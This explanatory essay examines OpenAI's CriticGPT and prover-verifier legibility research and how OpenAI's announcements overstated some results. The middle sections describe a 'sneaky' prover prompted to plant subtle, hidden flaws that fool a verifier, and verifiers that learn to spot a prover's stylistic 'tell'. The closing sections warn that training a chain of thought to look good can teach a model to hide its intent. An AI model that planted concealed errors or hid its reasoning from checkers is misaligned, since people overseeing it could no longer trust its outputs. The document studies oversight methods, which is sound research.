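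The gap between the models and the people was much larger on planted bugs, and McAleese and colleagues looked through the human critiques to find out why. They thought the most important reason was that contractors made fewer comments. Some contractors also did not know the Python libraries well enough, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot. The researchers thought it was "surely possible" to find people who could outperform the models. They compared the models with the experienced contractors OpenAI was using to train ChatGPT, which is relevant to RLHF but does not show that CriticGPT was better than expert programmers.

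To estimate how much the training helped, the researchers trained critics of several sizes and measured how often each missed a planted bug. Larger models missed fewer, with or without the training. The researchers extended the trend for models without it and estimated that such a model would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT when CriticGPT did not use the search. (Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.) They called the extrapolation "naive". The estimate also applies only to planted bugs, on which CriticGPT had an advantage because it had trained on similar ones. The researchers noticed that it had learned to ignore many types of error that were rare among planted bugs, so the training probably saved less compute on natural errors.

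The training also helped with natural bugs. The ordinary ChatGPT had received far more data and computing power than CriticGPT, so for a fairer comparison, the researchers trained a version of ChatGPT with amounts similar to CriticGPT's. Even without the search, CriticGPT found more of the natural bugs than this version and made fewer false claims.

### Errors in "flawless" training data

To see whether CriticGPT would be useful beyond code, the researchers ran it on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these were not about programming, although CriticGPT had been trained only on code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique at hand, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor rated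 "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time.

The two figures cannot be compared directly, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, while McAleese and colleagues give the 6% for "flawless" answers in general. Part of the difference may come from the critic picking out worse answers, and part from its comments helping reviewers see what was wrong. Either effect would help a company clean up its training data, but only the second would mean that critiques improve people's judgement. Some reviewers may also have accepted persuasive but false criticisms, and there was no independent answer key to check them against.

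The result still shows that the critic had learned something more general than how to find planted Python bugs. It found hundreds of errors that the normal process had missed. But reviewers found no serious problem in about three-quarters of the answers it flagged, so much of their effort was wasted. Starting with the critiques that the researchers' reward model scored highest raised the chance of finding a real problem and reduced the share of invented ones.

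### The experiment in which critics did not help

In all these tests, people judged whether a critique was good. McAleese and colleagues also measured more directly whether critiques helped people reach the right answer. They used problems from programming competitions, where a set of automatic tests shows whether a solution works. For each problem, they had a model write solutions until one passed and one failed. Contractors then had 20 minutes to decide which was correct, without running the code. Some saw a model-written critique of each solution.

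The critiques made at most a small difference to people's accuracy, and that difference could have been due to chance. People became less accurate as the problems got harder. The researchers described the results as "broadly negative".

The researchers suspected that an imbalance in computing power was the cause. The problems had to be hard enough that contractors could not solve them easily in the time allowed, and ChatGPT could solve such problems only occasionally, so the researchers had to generate many solutions to find a correct one. The critic got only one attempt at each solution and could not find the bugs in the failed ones. The researchers did not test whether a critic with more computing power would have done better.

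Saunders and colleagues had a similar problem two years earlier. Before measuring how many flaws people found, they tested whether critiques helped people choose the better of two summaries. They used the combined judgement of five unassisted people as the correct answer. Critiques written by people clearly improved the choices, but those written by models improved them only slightly, within the margin of error. They dropped the experiment because it needed so much human labour.

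This failure matters because RLHF raters mainly compare answers, usually without knowing whether either contains a bug. A list of possible bugs can make a review more complete without making it easier to choose between the answers. If a critic reports serious-sounding problems in both, the rater still has to work out which are real. False alarms, CriticGPT's main weakness, are therefore especially harmful in this setting.

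The test was also harsh, because the researchers used an early critic about the size of GPT-4, without the search procedure, and selected problems that were difficult for both people and models. The early critic's failure does not show that the final CriticGPT would also have failed. But McAleese and colleagues did not report repeating the experiment with the final version, so their positive results all depend on people's opinions of critiques or on whether a critique mentioned a known bug.

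### From better critiques to better models

The experiments show that a trained critic can help paid reviewers write much more complete reviews of short programs, and that reviewers can remove some of the critic's false claims. OpenAI's goal was to train better models, and McAleese and colleagues assumed that if contractors catch more bugs, their ratings will be more accurate and a model trained on those ratings will write better code. They did not test this assumption. The ideal experiment, they wrote, would train one model on ratings from assisted contractors and another on ratings from unassisted ones, then compare their code. They considered this too expensive.

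They also said the assumption might be wrong because a critic can remove some human biases but may add new ones, and consistent errors in ratings do more damage than random ones. When different contractors overlook different bugs, their mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of ratings. But if they all use the same critic and it always overlooks the same type of bug, the main model can learn that such bugs aren't penalized. This risk was realistic, because CriticGPT had already learned to ignore errors that were rare among the planted bugs.

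Invented bugs can lead contractors to mark down correct code. CriticGPT produced fewer of them than ChatGPT, but the researchers wrote that the absolute rate was "still quite high". In its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing invented bugs.

The low agreement between contractors makes the preference rates harder to interpret. Random disagreement pulls any preference rate towards 50%, so it could have made CriticGPT's advantage look smaller. But contractors may share a preference for longer or more confident critiques, which would make the advantage look larger. The results on whether critiques mentioned planted bugs are more trustworthy, since contractors agreed about that far more often. However, planted bugs are less typical of the mistakes that models really make. McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert the bugs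 instead, which might produce more realistic ones.

The programs in the study were also short. The critic never had to search several files or navigate a large project, and the researchers did not study bugs that are spread over many lines and hard to explain in a single comment. They acknowledged that the setting resembled the ChatGPT of 2024 but not the agents they expected in the future. Contractors also could not question the critic about its claims, as they could have in a debate or a longer exchange.

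McAleese and colleagues kept their CriticGPT dataset private because it came from the data OpenAI used to train the commercial version of ChatGPT. Other researchers therefore could not easily check or extend the results. Saunders and colleagues had released their training data and the results of their experiments with assisted reviewers.

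## The legibility paper: training solutions that a weaker model can check

CriticGPT helps people review answers that another model has already written. Kirchner and colleagues instead trained the model that writes the answers, so that people could check its work more easily. They called a solution legible if a reader could follow it well enough to notice any mistake. They compared legible solutions to written court opinions, which let outsiders check how judges justified a decision.

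A solution is legible if a reader can tell that it is right, even if the model found the answer in a different way from how it justifies it. The researchers therefore distinguished legibility from explainability, which means describing how the model actually reached its answer.

### What happened when only the answer counted

The researchers first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. A program compared the final number in each solution with the known answer, and the researchers then used PPO, the algorithm also used to train CriticGPT, to make correct solutions more likely.

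The model became much more accurate, but its solutions became harder to read. They grew longer because the model began solving each problem in several ways. Later in training, they were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. At about 8,000 training steps, the solutions were reaching the maximum length and accuracy dropped sharply.

Contractors then had 45 seconds to judge each solution from the starting model and from the same model after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps. They could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones, but they became slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions. OpenAI reported that they made nearly twice as many errors. Accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not solve reliably, where readers most need to be able to check its work.

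This differs from the weakness of RLHF that Leike had described, in which a model learns to satisfy raters who overlook its mistakes. Here the model was trained against an accurate answer key, without human judgement. Solving a problem several times may well help a model get it right, and the reward did not penalise solutions that people could not follow.

Kirchner and colleagues used a much smaller language model as the reader, rather than training on people's ratings of how clear each solution was. A small model costs less than human raters, and researchers can vary its size to study the effect of the gap between it and the model that writes the solutions. Kirchner's team also expected human feedback to become harder to get for advanced systems. They ran a study with contractors to find out whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check.

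### The prover-verifier game

The training method comes from *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which started from interactive proofs, a topic in theoretical computer science. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker but trusted verifier that the answer to a question is yes. The verifier can still learn from the prover, as long as it can check what the prover sends.

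The researchers trained small neural networks to play both prover and verifier. In one toy task, the verifier had to decide whether a picture of 10 by 10 squares contained a blue plus sign, but it could look at only part of the picture. The prover learned to send the location of the blue plus, and the verifier looked there and found it. When there was no blue plus, the prover sent the location of the most similar patch, and the verifier rejected it. The researchers then froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it, but the verifier still almost never accepted a false claim. By contrast, a verifier that had trained with a cooperative prover was easy to deceive.

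Kirchner and colleagues applied the idea to written solutions instead of yes-or-no questions. Their prover writes a solution to a problem, and their verifier gives it a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be correct. They called a prover checkable if it and the verifier meet two conditions:

- Completeness: for every problem, the prover's solution is correct and the verifier gives it a score of 1.
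- Soundness: the verifier gives a score of 0 to every incorrect solution that any prover from the same family of models could write.

Both conditions are necessary, because a verifier could accept all the correct solutions by accepting everything, and could be sound by rejecting everything. The researchers limited soundness to one family of models because they wanted to know whether a system can trust another system of a given size, design and training. Such a verifier only has to avoid being fooled by the kind of model that people ask for answers.

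Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, objected that this definition of completeness mixes correctness with ease of checking, since a model can get some problems wrong and still write easily checked solutions to the others. They proposed requiring only that the verifier accept correct solutions.

### Theorem 1 and its assumptions

The order in which the players choose their strategies turns out to matter a great deal. Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game and found several ways for it to go wrong:

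- If the prover commits to a strategy first, its best choice is to send messages that contain no information, because the verifier can adapt to anything else.
- If the verifier sees the problem before choosing a strategy, it can pick one that always gives the right answer to that problem, and it never has to check a proof.
- If both choose at once, before seeing the problem, they may settle on a strategy in which the verifier ignores the prover.

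These failures disappear when the verifier commits first and sees the problem only afterwards.

Kirchner and colleagues proved a similar result for their own version. In it, one prover plays two roles. In the helpful role it writes a solution h(x) to problem x and should be correct, and in the sneaky role it writes a solution s(x) and should be incorrect. Let v be the verifier's score for a solution, and let c be 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if not. The verifier tries to maximise

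R_V = −½ × average of l(v, c) over helpful solutions − ½ × average of l(v, c) over sneaky solutions

where l is a loss that reaches its minimum of zero only when the score equals c. The prover tries to maximise

R_P = ½ × average of r(v, c) over helpful solutions + ½ × average of r(v, 1 − c) over sneaky solutions

The second argument of r is 1 if the solution fits the role and 0 if it does not. The theorem needs a reward function with two properties:

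- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for any scores v₁ and v₂, so a solution that fits the role always earns more than one that does not.
- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂, so among solutions that fit the role, a more convincing one earns more.

Theorem 1 assumes that the prover can use any fixed rule for turning problems into solutions. Under this assumption, a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when they belong to a "verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium". In this equilibrium, the verifier commits first, anticipating the prover's best reply, and neither can do better by changing strategy.

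The proof has two directions. First, suppose the pair is complete and sound. The helpful prover's solutions are all correct and score 1, the maximum. Every incorrect solution scores 0, so the sneaky prover cannot find a better one. The verifier makes no mistakes, so it cannot improve either, and the players are in equilibrium.

Now suppose they are in equilibrium and the verifier's loss is zero. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, it could get a higher reward by switching to a correct solution. If the verifier gave one of the helpful prover's correct solutions less than the full score, its loss would be above zero. If any incorrect solution scored above 0, the sneaky prover could get a higher reward by using it. Each case contradicts the assumption, so the pair must be complete and sound.

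Kirchner and colleagues acknowledged that real language models do not meet these conditions. The models choose words partly at random and can represent only some of the possible rules, and their training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. The proof also assumes that the verifier can reach zero loss, which is unrealistic for a small neural network. In the experiments, the researchers aimed only for approximate versions of both conditions, with a prover that is usually correct and a verifier that withstands a limited set of attacks.

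Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, studied the protocol of Anil and colleagues, which they say Kirchner and colleagues also used. They showed that if the verifier can act at random and make some errors, an equilibrium no longer guarantees a valid proof system, and a valid proof system need not be an equilibrium. In their example, one input is much more common than the others, and the verifier can reduce its average loss by getting that input right, even if this makes it easy to fool on the rare ones. Their counterexample does not use the helpful and sneaky roles, so it does not contradict Theorem 1, but it means the case for the method has to rest on experiments.

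### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues added about 100,000 problems written by ChatGPT to an existing set of grade-school problems. They trained the prover on one half and the verifier on the other, so the two never trained on the same problem. Both models started from versions that had received a little extra training on maths, including derivations written by people. Each round had the following steps:

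1. The researchers collected solutions from the prover and balanced them so that half were correct and half incorrect. In the first round, these came from the starting model, and the incorrect ones were its natural mistakes.
2. They trained the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
3. They trained the prover with PPO against this verifier, assigning it the helpful or the sneaky role at random for each problem.
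4. They added solutions from the newly trained prover to the verifier's data for the next round, replacing some of the older ones.

To train the verifier, the researchers compared two solutions to the same problem. If the correct one has score V_c and the incorrect one V_i, the verifier's estimated probability that it has ranked them correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−(V_c − V_i)))

This probability, which training pushes up, is 50% when the scores are equal and 88% when the correct solution scores 2 higher. The scores can be any number, unlike the scores from 0 to 1 in the theorem, and a small penalty keeps them centred near zero.

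The helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different prompts. The sneaky prompt introduces a "dishonest mode" and presents the deception as a study aid. It instructs the model to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, not to point out the flaw, and to keep the rest as coherent as possible. It also says that the model will get negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious.

At the start of each round, the researchers reset both models to their original weights, so only the verifier's data changed between rounds. A trick that fooled the verifier in one round appeared in the next round's data as a labelled mistake, so the sneaky prover had to find a different trick to score well again. OpenAI described the training as finished when the sneaky prover could no longer find a new trick.

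Within a round, correct and incorrect solutions became more convincing to the verifier. The helpful prover's accuracy mostly rose, then fell somewhat towards the end, possibly because it shared its weights with the sneaky prover. In the main run, Kirchner and colleagues stopped each round once the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to reach that score.

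### The reward that worked best

The researchers tried three rewards for the prover. The most effective was the Signed Relative Convincingness reward. For a batch of solutions to one problem in one role, it first subtracts the average verifier score from each score, so that the centred scores average zero. The reward is then

correctness sign × role sign × centred score, if the centred score is above 0

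−1, otherwise

The correctness sign is +1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one. The role sign is +1 for the helpful role and −1 for the sneaky role. Suppose that a batch has centred scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2:

| Solution | Correct? | Centred score | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| B | no | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| C | yes | −1 | −1 | −1 |
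| D | no | −2 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, only the correct and convincing solution A earns a positive reward. In the sneaky role, only the incorrect but convincing solution B does, and A receives the largest penalty.

Solutions C and D get a fixed penalty of −1 in both roles because their scores are below average. Without this penalty, multiplying the signs and scores would have given the helpful prover a reward of (−1) × (+1) × (−2) = 2 for D, the same as for A, even though D is wrong and the verifier gave it a low score. The sneaky prover would have received a reward of 1 for C, even though C is correct.

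It also means that a helpful prover earns no more for C, which is correct, than for D, which is wrong. The researchers accepted this because they wanted the prover to focus first on convincing the verifier. A wrong solution can even earn more than a correct one. If B had a centred score of 0.5, it would get −0.5 in the helpful role, while C would still get −1. Theorem 1 requires that a solution that fits the role always earns more than one that does not, so it does not cover the reward that worked best in practice.

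### Why the other rewards did worse

The Correctness-Gated Convincingness reward is closer to the theorem. A solution that fits the prover's role receives the verifier's score as its reward, and any other solution gets a fixed penalty of −2. With this reward, the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. The sneaky prover needed fewer training steps to succeed in round 3 than in round 1, and the number started to rise only from round 5.

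The likely reason is that the verifier learned to identify who had written a solution instead of checking whether it was right. Most helpful solutions are correct and most sneaky ones are incorrect, so if the two also differ in style, a verifier can predict correctness from style without checking the maths. Anil and colleagues had warned of this problem in 2021, writing that a verifier might detect a prover's "tell".

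Kirchner and colleagues tested for this by training a very small model to guess which role had produced a solution. With the Signed Relative Convincingness reward, the model guessed almost perfectly by the end of the first round but did little better than chance in the last round. With the Correctness-Gated reward, the two roles remained easy to tell apart throughout.

The third reward was the verifier's score with no roles, which is how RLHF normally uses a reward model. The researchers called the procedure "iterative goodharting", after the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people optimise for it. They trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, added its solutions to the verifier's training data, and started again. The verifiers generally became harder to exploit, but not always more robust to provers trained with the other two rewards. In a small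 pilot study, contractors judged the solutions with about the same accuracy in every round.

These comparisons do not settle which reward makes solutions most legible. The researchers had chosen the mix of old and new solutions to suit Signed Relative Convincingness and reused it for the Correctness-Gated reward. They did not show people any solutions from the Correctness-Gated runs, because that training had gone worse.

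### How strong the verifier should be

The verifier in the main experiment used about a thousandth of the prover's pre-training compute. Training went similarly with verifiers that used up to about a sixtieth, but failed with much smaller or larger ones.

With a verifier at one ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover's solutions degenerated. One answer to the problem about Shawna's father began with a long series of promises to define "useful concepts" and concluded that "he paid a total of 385 dollars". A verifier that weak may be unable to check even a clear solution, in which case the prover gets no extra reward for writing one.

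When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not become more robust over the rounds. The researchers suggested that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself. A strong verifier can also follow solutions that a weaker reader can't, which may put less pressure on the prover to write clearly. The researchers could not rule out that training would have worked at these sizes with different settings.

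This sensitivity could be a problem for the method's long-term purpose. As models improve, developers would have to keep finding a verifier weak enough to encourage clear writing but strong enough to check the work. The workable range was fairly wide in these experiments, with the largest successful verifier using about sixteen times as much compute as the smallest.

The researchers also attacked the verifiers with new provers trained only to be sneaky, to check that the verifiers were not robust merely because the helpful and sneaky provers shared weights. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood every attack after the first round, for the full 8,000 steps the researchers ran. Verifiers with a thousandth of the compute remained vulnerable to two of the three types of attack until round 4.

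In another test, the researchers gave the verifier sets of the helpful prover's solutions, exactly half of them correct. The solution it scored highest was more often correct in later rounds. Since the proportion of correct solutions was fixed, the prover's greater accuracy alone doesn't explain this improvement. Neither test establishes soundness in the strict sense, which covers every prover in the model family. The researchers did not try many standard attacks on neural networks, and they noted that a fuller evaluation would include them.

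### The main study with people

The main human study used solutions from the starting model, the model trained only for correctness, and the helpful prover at the end of each round. For each problem, the researchers chose at most one correct and one incorrect solution from each model. They left out problems on which a model's solutions were all correct or all incorrect, about a third of the problems in each round.

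The 75 contractors had the same 45 seconds per solution. They could not use a calculator or paper, and nobody told them whether they had judged correctly. They worked for at most four hours, to limit practice effects and tiredness. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four contractors whose results were no better than chance.

One example task asks for the total weight of a container holding five animals. The proposed solution states that "the pink frog is a green toad" but adds up the weights correctly and gets the right answer, 260 pounds. The instructions told contractors to overlook problems with language and concentrate on the maths. They also said contractors might not have time to read everything.

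The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately with each round. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as the starting model's, and the prover was considerably more accurate than the starting model. Its solutions were much easier to judge than those of the model trained only for correctness.

The final solutions were more accurate than the ones the model wrote before this training, but no more legible. Legibility improved over the rounds, but only enough to make up for an earlier loss. The result is still useful, because ordinary training for correctness had made legibility much worse. It also supports the researchers' main hypothesis, because people could follow the solutions even though the prover had been trained to satisfy a small model, without any human ratings of clarity. The researchers said they found this surprising.

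The solutions became more explicit. In OpenAI's example, the starting model solved the problem about Shawna's father in two short lines, giving Shawna's age and then her father's. By round 5, the helpful prover named each quantity before calculating it and ended by restating what the answer meant.

### Sneaky solutions and the flawed pilot

The main study included none of the sneaky prover's solutions. Contractors had to find only mistakes that the helpful prover had made while trying to be correct. The study therefore shows that people can judge a model rewarded for being right, but it provides little evidence about whether they can catch one trained to mislead them.

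Sneaky solutions did change over the rounds. Early ones often contained several obvious mistakes. In a first-round answer about how many glasses of lemonade a boy had left to sell, the prover discussed the meaning of "lemonade" and speculated about the boy's relatives. Later solutions were mostly sound, with one error in a plausible place. In a problem from round 3, two flatmates want to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon covers 400. They need 2.875 gallons, so they have to buy three. The sneaky prover's only mistake was writing that 1,150 divided by 400 was 3.25. It rounded this up to four gallons and concluded that each person owed $100 instead of $75.

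Kirchner and colleagues used GPT-4 to rate short portions of these solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds, while the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low. This suggests that the flaws became concentrated in fewer places, but the low ratings also mean that GPT-4 could still find them.

The claim that sneaky solutions increasingly fool people rests on the earlier ten-person pilot, which the researchers call potentially flawed. The contractors had a minute for each solution. They labelled a comparatively high share of the sneaky solutions correctly, but that share fell over the rounds. Because they judged the rounds in order, tiredness could explain the fall even if the solutions became no more deceptive. Practice could also have hidden a larger effect.

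The paper's abstract reports this finding alongside the main study's result, without the warning given later in the paper. The difference in the strength of the evidence matters because the researchers claimed that legibility carries over from small models to people in two ways. They found good evidence that solutions a small verifier can check more easily are also easier for people to check, but only weak evidence that solutions that fool the verifier also fool people.

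The researchers suggested that the sneaky prover could also produce flawed work for training critics, as contractors had done by hand for CriticGPT. However, the prover had learned to plant errors in simple maths, not code.

### The legibility tax

The final prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a difference called the legibility tax. According to OpenAI, the prover improved about half as much as the other model. Kim and Lee read the final accuracies as about 60% for the prover and 80% for the other model.

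In the 2022 essay that the term comes from, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike defined a performance tax as the ability a model loses when developers align it. He proposed measuring the tax by the extra computing power the aligned model needs to make up the loss. For example, if the model has to attempt every task twice, the tax is 100%.

Leike argued that companies selling AI could hardly afford such taxes, since even a 10% tax might drive customers to a competitor. But for automated alignment research, he thought a model costing ten or even a hundred times as much to run might be acceptable. By this reasoning, the legibility tax would be a serious obstacle for ChatGPT but a smaller one for the automated researcher the Superalignment team wanted to build. This assumes that extra computing power can make up for the lost accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues measured the tax only in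 accuracy, so their result does not show how much computing power that would take.

They also thought their estimate might be too pessimistic. They had used a single text both to work out the answer and to present it, and they suspected that separating the two tasks would reduce or even remove the tax. On the other hand, they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to follow. A well-chosen stopping point might have made the prover-verifier method look less impressive by comparison, but they did not know of a principled way to choose one.

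### Easy problems with known answers

All of these results come from grade-school maths problems, which are easy and have solutions that follow a fairly standard pattern. The starting model had also seen some of the training problems before, but training went much the same way when the researchers repeated it from a model without the extra maths practice. They wanted to try harder maths and programming next.

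The method also needs an answer key, because training the verifier and rewarding the prover both depend on whether each solution is correct. A program checks only the final answer, so it counts a solution as correct even if the reasoning is wrong and the answer is right by luck. Some of the ChatGPT-written problems may also have had wrong answers in the key, although the researchers did not find that this made much difference.

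The need for an answer key is the most serious limitation for the Superalignment plan. Nobody knows the correct answers to open questions in alignment research, and if they did, they would have less need to check a model's reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that a model trained to be legible on many subjects with known answers would remain legible on subjects without them. That is possible, but they trained on only one dataset and did not test whether it happens. They left the problem of training with few or no known answers to future work.

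Some judgements are also hard to justify in words. The researchers gave the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but struggle to explain. Training a model to write clear solutions would not help much with such a task.

The time limit makes it harder to apply the human results to advanced AI. Most adults can check a grade-school maths solution with a few minutes and a calculator, so the researchers made the task difficult by giving contractors 45 seconds, to stand in for work that is difficult in itself. A clearer layout may be enough to help a reader who is short of time, but a reader who does not understand the subject may accept a false step no matter how clearly the model presents it.

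Contractors also only had to say whether a solution was right or wrong. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) pointed out that this study and many others on scalable oversight did not check whether judges had found the actual error. A judge who rejects a solution because it looks strange may be right for the wrong reason, and that habit may fail on harder problems. They built a set of expert-labelled errors in subjects such as medicine, science and programming so that researchers could test whether judges find the real error. They considered it an open question whether solutions would stay legible as problems got harder. If solutions did not stay legible, researchers would need to know whether the helpful prover had begun to rely on misleading arguments.

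### The risk of training the chain of thought

The solutions in these experiments were also the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before its final answer. Researchers can read a chain of thought for signs that a model is pursuing something other than its task. Kirchner and colleagues warned that any training pressure on this text might limit the model's accuracy and worsen "deceptive alignment," by which they meant a model hiding its intent. Their own method rewarded the model when its reasoning looked good to a checker, and a model trained this way may learn to leave out whatever the checker would mark down.

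They proposed using two models instead. The first would reason in whatever way gave the most accurate answers, and nobody would train its chain of thought to look good. The second would turn that reasoning into a clear proof for people to check. Kim and Lee later built a system of this kind that kept almost all of its accuracy, though they did not test it with people.

Splitting the work this way would leave the original reasoning available for inspection, but people would mostly read the rewritten version. A good proof can show them that an answer is correct, but not how the first model reached it or what else that model considered. Anyone looking for signs of hidden intent would still have to read the original, however hard it is to follow.

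## How OpenAI presented the results

OpenAI published a short announcement with each paper, and much of the press coverage relied on these announcements. The company got the main numbers right, but it described some results more favourably than the experiments justify and left out the research plan behind the work.

### What "60% of the time" means

In the second sentence of the CriticGPT announcement, OpenAI wrote that people who review ChatGPT's code with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". Further down, OpenAI explained that this figure came from having a second contractor compare two critiques, one written with CriticGPT's help and one without. The second contractor preferred the assisted critique more than 60% of the time. Many readers would take the earlier sentence to mean that people judged the code more accurately with CriticGPT's help.

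OpenAI did not mention that the rate would have been 50% if CriticGPT had made no difference. The advantage is real, but it shows only that other contractors preferred the assisted reviews. The announcement also left out an experiment with competition problems, in which McAleese and colleagues found no significant benefit from critiques when people tried to tell correct programs from incorrect ones.

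The researchers themselves had described the experiment, which used an early critic, in an appendix and left it out of the abstract. An announcement of a few hundred words can't cover every appendix. Still, this was the only experiment in which a known right answer showed whether people's verdicts had improved, and "outperform" suggests that they had.

OpenAI also wrote that people using CriticGPT produced more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, and fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT working alone. Both statements are true, but the assisted critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, and they contained more invented bugs than those of unassisted people. A careful reader could work this out from OpenAI's chart, which showed results for people, CriticGPT, and the two together.

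OpenAI went beyond the paper in claiming that it could use the search procedure, which balances missed bugs against false alarms, to produce critiques "as helpful as possible for RLHF". McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would help contractors most.

Some of the omissions made CriticGPT look less impressive. OpenAI did not mention that contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time when the bugs were planted. Instead, it gave the preference rates of about 60% from the more realistic tests on natural bugs. It also left out the errors that CriticGPT had found in training answers rated "flawless".

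The announcement also has a list of four limitations:

- OpenAI had trained CriticGPT on short answers, and supervising future agents would require methods for long and complex tasks.
- Models still invent bugs, and trainers sometimes make mistakes after reading about them.
- The research covered errors that a critic can point to in one place, while real mistakes may be spread across an answer.
- If a task is extremely complex, even an expert with a model's help may not be able to judge the answer.

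The warning about complex tasks comes closest to describing the competition result. But OpenAI described this as a possible problem with extremely difficult work, when its researchers had already seen critiques fail to help with problems that a small program could check. OpenAI also didn't say that nobody had tested whether better critiques lead to a better model. It said only that the approach "has promise" for producing better training data, which is a fair summary.

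OpenAI said it was beginning to build such critics into its rating process, but it gave no date and did not explain how it would judge whether they helped. McAleese and colleagues noted that there were few long-term studies of how such tools affect contractors' productivity and the quality of the final model. Using critics in production could have provided that evidence only if OpenAI measured the results.

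### Superintelligence "without direct human oversight"

In the legibility announcement, OpenAI listed the method's main drawback, the trade-off between performance and legibility, as its first key finding. It said the method achieved only half the improvement that came from training for correct answers alone, and called narrowing this gap an important goal for alignment research.

OpenAI's general claims were much bolder than those in the legibility paper. OpenAI called the method "essential" for ensuring that outputs are correct and easy to check, while Kirchner and colleagues called it only a "plausible technique" for making outputs more legible.

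OpenAI made its strongest claims in its conclusion. It said a significant advantage of the method is that it relies less on people to demonstrate or judge legibility. It wrote that this "autonomy" was particularly relevant to future superintelligent systems, where the goal is to align AI reliably "without direct human oversight".

With the small verifier, people don't have to rate how clear each solution is, but the method still needs a set of known correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues expected the method to be less relevant in fields where correct answers are too difficult or expensive to collect. By that standard, aligning a superintelligence is one of the least suitable uses for the method in its current form.

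OpenAI acknowledged in the next paragraph that it had tried only one dataset and that its method still needed known answers. It then predicted, in the same sentence, that such methods would be "instrumental" in developing AI whose outputs are correct and verifiable. Unlike the CriticGPT announcement, this one has no separate list of limitations, though the researchers discussed limitations under seven headings in their paper.

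The phrase "without direct human oversight" also fits poorly with the purpose of the research. Kirchner and colleagues proposed the game as a possible method of scalable oversight, in which people remain the judges but get help. They wrote that they ultimately care about legibility to humans. OpenAI may have meant only that people could not check every output of a superintelligent system unaided, which was also the starting point of the July 2023 plan. But a reader unfamiliar with that plan could easily conclude that the aim was to remove people from the process.

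### Solutions that "initially confuse" people

Kirchner and colleagues reported that, as training went on, people became less accurate at judging solutions from the sneaky prover, the model trained to write convincing wrong solutions. But OpenAI wrote that the sneaky prover produces answers that "initially confuse human evaluators", which most naturally suggests that people were fooled at first and then got better at noticing the errors.

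OpenAI may have mistakenly confused people with the verifier. Elsewhere in the announcement, it correctly explained that the sneaky prover can "initially" fool the verifier with ease, and that the same trick stops working once the verifier has trained on it. The contractors did not go through this training. Or OpenAI may have meant only that the solutions are confusing at first glance.

OpenAI's two examples show why errors in later solutions might be harder to catch. Both solutions answer a question about the age of Shawna's father, who is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly works out that Shawna is 9, then claims that 9 times 5 is 36. Anyone who knows the multiplication table can spot this error. In the third round, it multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, making Shawna 15 and her father 75. The arithmetic is correct, so a reader has to go back to the question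 to find the error.

The finding about people was weak because the small pilot study had design flaws, and OpenAI would have had good reason to leave it out. Instead, it replaced a tentative warning with a more comforting statement that the study did not support at all. This matters for an alignment method because, if the pilot was right, the same training that makes honest solutions easier to check also makes the model better at deceiving people.

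OpenAI was similarly confident about the verifier, which it said "effectively distinguishes" correct solutions from incorrect ones, even those designed to mislead. It also said training ends when the sneaky prover can no longer convince the verifier. But in the main run, the researchers stopped each round once the sneaky prover had succeeded, though this took longer in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues cautioned that their tests of the verifier's robustness were "far from complete".

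"Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs" also warned that training a model's chain of thought to look good might encourage the model to hide its intentions. OpenAI told readers that it had optimised the chain of thought to be easy for weaker models to verify, but did not pass on the warning. Few people would need the warning to understand a method for grade-school maths, but it matters much more once the company suggests using the method on superintelligent systems, whose hidden intentions would be a serious danger.

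### The missing team and the "mainline plan"

In the versions archived in 2026, neither announcement names the Superalignment team. The papers and announcements also differ in how they credit its two former leaders:

| Document | Superalignment team | Leike | Sutskever |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT paper | named | author | thanked |
| CriticGPT announcement | not named | not listed | not listed |
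| Legibility paper | named | author | not listed |
| Legibility announcement | not named | contributor | not listed |

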